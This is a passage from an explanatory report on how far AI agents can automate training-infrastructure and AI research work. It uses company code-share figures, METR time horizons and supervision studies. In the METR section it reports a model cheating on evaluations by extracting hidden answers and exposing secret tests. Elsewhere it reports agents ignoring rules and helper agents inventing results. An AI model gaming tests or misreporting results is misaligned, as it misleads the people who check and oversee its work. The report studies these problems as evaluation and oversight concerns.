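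Another option is to give agents the records of past incidents, as OpenAI does. This takes very little computing time, but the agent can't take new measurements on the faulty machines. The records also reveal a company's code, data and methods, so companies have good reason to keep them private. Few companies would let an untested agent practise on a run worth millions of dollars.

### Whether skill on small systems carries over

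Agents are likely to be useful on large clusters because much of the work consists of reading code and comparing records, which they can do far faster than people. OpenAI considers debugging a possible early sign of broader research ability, partly because many problems require searching through a lot of information without building new infrastructure. An agent that found seven bad servers in an hour instead of several days would save a great deal of chip time, even if an engineer had to check its answer.

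An agent also wouldn't have to handle every interruption itself. Ordinary software can already restart a job and replace a server that has clearly failed, and agents are good at writing such software. They could also catch many mistakes by testing on eight GPUs before the main run.

The strongest reason for doubt is that agents in small tests almost never encounter failing hardware. Pre-training on Singularity-Bench takes 48 chip-hours, while Llama 3's training had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, about one attempt in a thousand would be interrupted, so good scores on such tests are almost no evidence of how an agent would handle a broken chip.

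Agents also rely heavily on trial and error with experiments that use little compute. Claude Fable 5 ran 811 experiments on the nanoGPT speedrun. A one-hour experiment on Llama 3's cluster uses 16,384 GPU-hours, so an agent would have to learn much more from each one. Each mistake would also waste more compute, and the agent would have many more chances to make one during a run lasting months.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small model on one H100, but OpenAI cautions in the system card that this does not demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". The debugging results are more encouraging, though they also leave out most of the work of operating a run.

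The evidence supports using agents to assist engineers on a large cluster, but it is too limited to justify putting one in charge. Agents may be capable of much more, and a trial on a few hundred chips with deliberately introduced faults would be an affordable way to find out.

A team restarting training after a long pause could also begin with a cluster about the size of K2's. The K2 team trained its 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs and had hardware problems almost every week, rather than every few hours. At that rate, people and agents would have time to investigate each fault properly and build up the experience they need before moving to a larger cluster.

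## AI-written code inside the companies that train models

No public test has an agent work on a training run that uses thousands of chips, but AI companies do such work every day and publish some figures on how much their models contribute. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code base in September 2026. That figure covers all of Anthropic's software, including software unrelated to training, and it measures the share of code Claude wrote rather than the share of work it did. Anthropic's pace of progress has risen far less than its output of code.

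### What the code shares count

The September figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" there, so it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits. Readers also can't tell how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. The figure is based on internal records, and Anthropic warns that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

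Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared production code base in May 2026. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

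This difference also matters for judging older claims. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and articles that autumn reported him saying this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this, estimating that the AI-written share was nearer to 50% of merged lines, and close to 90% only if throwaway scripts were counted.

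In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an Anthropic spokesperson's company-wide range for the share of code written by AI. It also reported a much lower figure that Microsoft's chief executive had given in 2025. Google gave its own share in April 2026.

| Date | Company | AI's share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
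| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | Code at the company | Fortune |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic | Nearer to 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70 to 90% | Code at the company | Fortune |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code | Google |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | "Contributions" | Infobae |

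The rise at Anthropic is far too large for changing definitions to explain. The differences between companies are less informative because each company may count different things. Microsoft's figure is too old to show where the company stands now.

### A larger share of much more code

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code can exceed 80% even if engineers write as much as they did before. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that engineer had typed as much as in 2024 and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would have been seven-eighths, or 87.5%.

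Engineers seem to write less code by hand, though the share of code written by AI doesn't show this on its own. Anthropic describes engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, and one employee had not written any code for about five months.

The newest figures are harder to interpret. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, also from the prospectus, that the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, the remaining tenth would be more than 4.5 times what an average engineer produced in 2024. People are very unlikely to be typing that much. Some of the remainder is probably code that other programs generated or AI-written code that Anthropic failed to trace, or the two figures may count code differently.

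If both figures use the same measure, going from 8 to 45 times the 2024 level is more than a fivefold increase in a single quarter. This does not show that useful work grew fivefold. Anthropic calls the earlier eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's public interface to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company would hardly have had someone spend that long on them, so they didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

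The quality of the code is less certain than its quantity. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

### The R&D Automation Index

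Anthropic also tries to measure its models' share of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype that the company introduced in September 2026. It rates research and development tasks on a scale from AL0 to AL5 that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The levels that matter most for reading the result are:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
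|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct the work closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude reached AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. This means more than 64% was at AL3, where Claude did large parts of the task but people directed it closely. Saying that Claude "leads" at AL4 is generous, since a person still sets the task and supervises it.

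Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The models may overrate AI's contribution if people made important decisions in unrecorded conversations, or underrate it if employees didn't mention routine help from AI. Outsiders can't check either possibility without the records.

If the method was the same in both months, the rise is too large to dismiss, but a threshold can exaggerate how sudden a change was. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised a large share of the work to AL4 within a few months while changing people's daily work only a little.

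The 26% also doesn't separate the training pipeline from the rest of AI research. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Companies could use the list to sort their records into categories such as writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next. If they also did this for training infrastructure, outsiders could see whether AI leads the debugging of large runs or mostly leads easier work.

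### Reports from training work

Companies say much less about training software in particular, and most of what they publish consists of single examples.

The most detailed account comes from Anthropic. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude examined the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days, which would make Claude 8 to 12 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days.

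This goes beyond OpenAI's tests of debugging, which use records of past bugs, because Claude could take new measurements on a live system. But the case was favourable because the crashes were obvious, they had begun with a known upgrade, and Claude could reproduce them at will. None of this is true of the errors from a chip that occasionally returns a wrong number. Anthropic also chose the example, and one success doesn't show how often Claude fails.

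OpenAI has said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it released in February 2026, helped debug the model's own training. This is evidence that the model was used on a real training run, but it doesn't show how much of the debugging the model did or how long people would have taken without it.

In 2025, Google published a measured result from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and tests many versions of a program. The agent made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

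In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a wider role for Claude. According to Infobae, the work includes running experiments, generating and processing training data, and automating evaluations, all parts of a training pipeline. Anthropic says this work has helped it train and run models with less computing power. The company has a commercial reason to emphasise this, since it sells Claude Code to other companies and was trying to attract investors.

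Hiring offers a different kind of evidence. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's staff records, tool use and hiring decisions in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. The study isn't independent, because two of its four authors are economists at the company. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the study found that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires after early 2025, while the total number of technical staff kept growing.

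Performance engineers, whose job is to make software run faster, were among those most affected. One interviewee said Claude had changed what the team needed from new employees almost overnight, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. That fits agents' strong results in speeding up existing training code. But Anthropic still hires experienced engineers, which suggests that Claude can't do the whole job.

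### Why the whole job speeds up less

The formula for speeding up a program also works for a job. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

The people's 20% now takes up most of the time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would be only five times as fast:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
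|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |

The share in this formula is a share of the time the work would have taken people, not of the lines of code. Engineers also decide what to build, read other people's code, wait for experiments and work out why a result looks strange. If writing code took half of their time and AI did 80% of the writing, AI would be doing only 40% of the job. Even if AI did that part ten times as fast as people, the whole job would be less than 1.6 times as fast.

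AI can also create work for people. If reviewing the AI's output in the first example takes another 10% of the original time, the overall speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude review proposed changes too. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on Anthropic's chat website.

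Wilmers and colleagues also found that even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Business Today reported in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Business Today also reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people. If so, an infinitely fast model would make a session only 1.25 times as fast. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80% as a share of delays, not of the whole session, in which case a faster model could help more.

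The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that tasks are done one at a time. An engineer can run several agents at once and direct one while another works. Little time is then lost when an agent has to wait, and the limit is how many agents one person can direct well.

It is too optimistic in another way, because it leaves out computing time. A training experiment that takes twelve hours on a cluster still takes twelve hours when an agent has written the code. Agents can make the experiment more efficient or choose a smaller one, but an engineer who gets the code in five minutes instead of a day may still wait until the next morning for the result.

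### Measured gains in productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI models. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought through the question.

METR has shown how wrong such estimates can be. In a randomised trial in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than current ones, so the slowdown is out of date. In February 2026, METR thought that developers were probably faster with AI, but it considered its new data unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks that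 they didn't want to do without AI. The gap between belief and measurement in the first trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its lack of detail, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The March poll was larger, but it also relied on people's estimates of how they would have worked without AI.

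Studies of developers in general find more modest gains. A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a code base, so it is closer to a finished piece of work than a line of code is. It can still be trivial, and developers may split the same work into more pull requests when an agent writes the code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Taking the highest figure, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula implies that coding is a little over a third of the work of producing a release. This is only an illustration, since the two percentages may not describe the same developers, but one would expect this pattern if people still do most of the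 other work.

Anthropic's staff have better models than most of these developers and much more experience with them, so their gains could well be larger. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is the company's own judgement, and the pace of progress is much harder to measure than the number of pull requests. But of these measures, the pace of progress is the most relevant to replacing engineers, because it concerns what their work achieves.

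The finding is compatible with large gains for individuals. If employees really did produce four times as much, the overall pace of progress would still less than double if their work had taken up less than two-thirds of the time needed. Waiting for experiments could easily account for the rest. The finding is much harder to reconcile with the idea that a 45-fold increase in code means a similar increase in progress.

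This AI work also takes a great deal of computing power. Business Standard reports that since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower, but engineers rebuilding a pipeline this way would need many chips to run their agents, in addition to those for training.

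## How much human direction the work still needs

When agents write most of the code, people still choose the goal, notice wrong results, decide when to stop and approve changes. Agents need less of this direction than they used to, but they still need a lot. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. In an independent test on open research questions, agents did the engineering themselves but produced poor research. This suggests that agents could work alone for longer when rebuilding a familiar kind of pipeline than when inventing a better one.

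### What people still decide

Suppose an engineer decides that slow restarts after failures are the problem most worth fixing in a training run, and asks an agent to speed them up. The agent halves the restart time, but only because its code no longer restores the run's position in the data, and somebody has to notice this. If the agent's next three designs also fail, somebody has to decide whether to try another or accept slow restarts. Somebody also has to approve any new code before it runs on thousands of GPUs.

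OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of work. People at the company set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks and found that high-level planning made up a very small share of the tokens. That small share is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, because a one-sentence decision can lead to thousands of lines of code.

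There is also far more work to check. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays every day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At eight hours per workday, that is about 46 hours of agent activity. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day on review would have roughly ten minutes for each hour of agent activity, so people have to choose which results to check.

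### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The figure doesn't mean that the model itself works for 12 hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

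To find the horizon, METR records how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. A simple version of the curve is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ 50% horizon)

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. With that value, the formula gives:

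| Task length for a person | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 33% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 67% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 7 minutes | 99% |

The 80% horizon here is only a quarter of the 50% horizon, because a model that fails at half of the 12-hour tasks still fails at many shorter ones. A real model's curve may be steeper or flatter, which would change the ratio. Opus 4.6's actual results show a similar gap. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

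The right horizon depends on how easily people can check the work. If an engineer can test a new kernel in a minute, a 50% success rate is fine because the agent can try again. If an agent has to respond to a hardware failure at night with nobody watching, even 80% is too low.

### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate a model's 50% time horizon only if its test includes tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

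METR has since added much longer tasks and published the results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is rough because the lengths of the added tasks are also estimates.

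The tasks are also tidier than most engineering work. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. On a training cluster, computing time is scarce and a single wrong command can delete a checkpoint. A model with a one-week horizon therefore can't necessarily run a cluster unattended for a week, or do everything an engineer does in that time.

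### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has three horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

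| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, so shorter tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with tasks it may not have been able to solve honestly. Counting them as failures may penalize it for tasks it could have solved honestly. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

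METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The judgement doesn't cover newer models such as Astra.

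For someone supervising an agent, cheating matters more than the exact time horizon. An engineer who accepts every change that passes the tests would also accept changes that pass by cheating, so a person or a separate program has to check how the agent passed.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the tasks and steer the work, so this is a much weaker claim than having built an independent researcher.

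OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at real tasks from its researchers, and excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention could range from a one-line clarification to redirecting an agent that was stuck, so the figure doesn't measure how much work people did.

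The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The increase over seven months is large, although OpenAI acknowledges that some of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents.

The differences between kinds of work are more useful for judging whether agents could rebuild a pipeline. This table combines figures from OpenAI with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian account of the same update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

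| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do better at monitoring than at writing code, but a monitoring task can be as simple as reporting that a healthy run is still healthy, so the 79% score doesn't show how often an agent would catch a rare fault. The low score for serving code fits the results on InfraDev, where every model resolved only one of the ten vLLM tasks. Agents still usually need help building environments, which is a large part of modern post-training.

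TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. But agents have taken over some routine support. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He compares it with an estimate 33 times as long, based on METR's benchmark, and argues that the gap is growing.

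OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, were 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85 for tasks of two to four hours in October and 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54 for tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length of a task therefore cut the odds by a little over a third. If shorter tasks follow the same pattern, and tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the horizons are:

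| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure, but two points are too few for an exact estimate, and 16 minutes is far outside the range they cover. The check also supports his view that the 80% horizon has grown slowly.

However, the 50% horizon more than doubled in the same seven months, a rate of about one doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This progress helps engineers who check the results much more than those who want to stop checking.

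The comparison with METR is also less unfavorable than a factor of 33 makes it seem. METR's times are for people with general skills who are new to the task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who know its software well, a task it puts at two hours could count as up to 20 hours on METR's scale.

### Good engineering and poor research

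An independent test shows more directly where agents need help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model that analyses tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and people who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

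Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of model credits, GPUs for experiments and internet access.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced their results. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that needed human help was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

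The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector of the intended kind could work.

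Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Similarly, people gained more than agents from extra time in RE-Bench, although those results are from 2024.

Some of the other failures would matter on an engineering project too. The agents ignored limits on length and rules about how to divide their time, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. In one run, an agent saved an access token in its code repository. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. An agent managing a long training run would need closer supervision on points like these than on the code.

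Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and got similar results. This time the agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused, but it found a dataset with real changes in the data, which Opus had mostly failed to do.

Two questions are a very small sample, and newer models might do better. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the engineering result is hard to attribute to bias, because it goes against what most of the collaborators expected.

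METR's November tests also found weak judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, but that has little to do with training pipelines. The evaluation result is relevant because a pipeline has to include good tests of the model it trains, although an engineer could reuse existing tests instead of designing new ones.

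### Whether supervision is the hard part

One view is that supervision is the last skill agents lack, and that they will soon learn it too. The rise in unaided success at OpenAI and the growing share of research work that Claude leads on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index both support this view. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

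Agents have begun to contribute ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

Progress may also be speeding up. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of capability has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI probably a large part of the cause by late 2026. That is slightly less than a doubling, which Anthropic said in September it had not sustained. METR's public report is heavily redacted, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

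The opposing view is that supervision is the hard part of the job. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team that tested agents on unpublished questions, argues that the slowest tasks would still limit overall progress even if agents did the others a hundred times as fast. Judgement may also improve more slowly than coding, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

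Rebuilding a pipeline should need less human judgement than research does, because the goal is known, many methods are public, and tests can check much of the software quickly. An agent whose code fails a test can try again without human help. The evidence suggests that this part of the work needs less and less supervision.

Other parts of the work look more like research. An engineer who chooses the training data or decides whether to stop a run when the loss rises may not learn for weeks whether the choice was right. Agents therefore get little reliable feedback to learn from on these decisions, and a mistake can waste millions of GPU-hours. After a long pause in training, a team might need far fewer engineers to write code, but it would still need some people who could make these decisions. Such people would be hard to find if the experienced engineers had moved on to other work.
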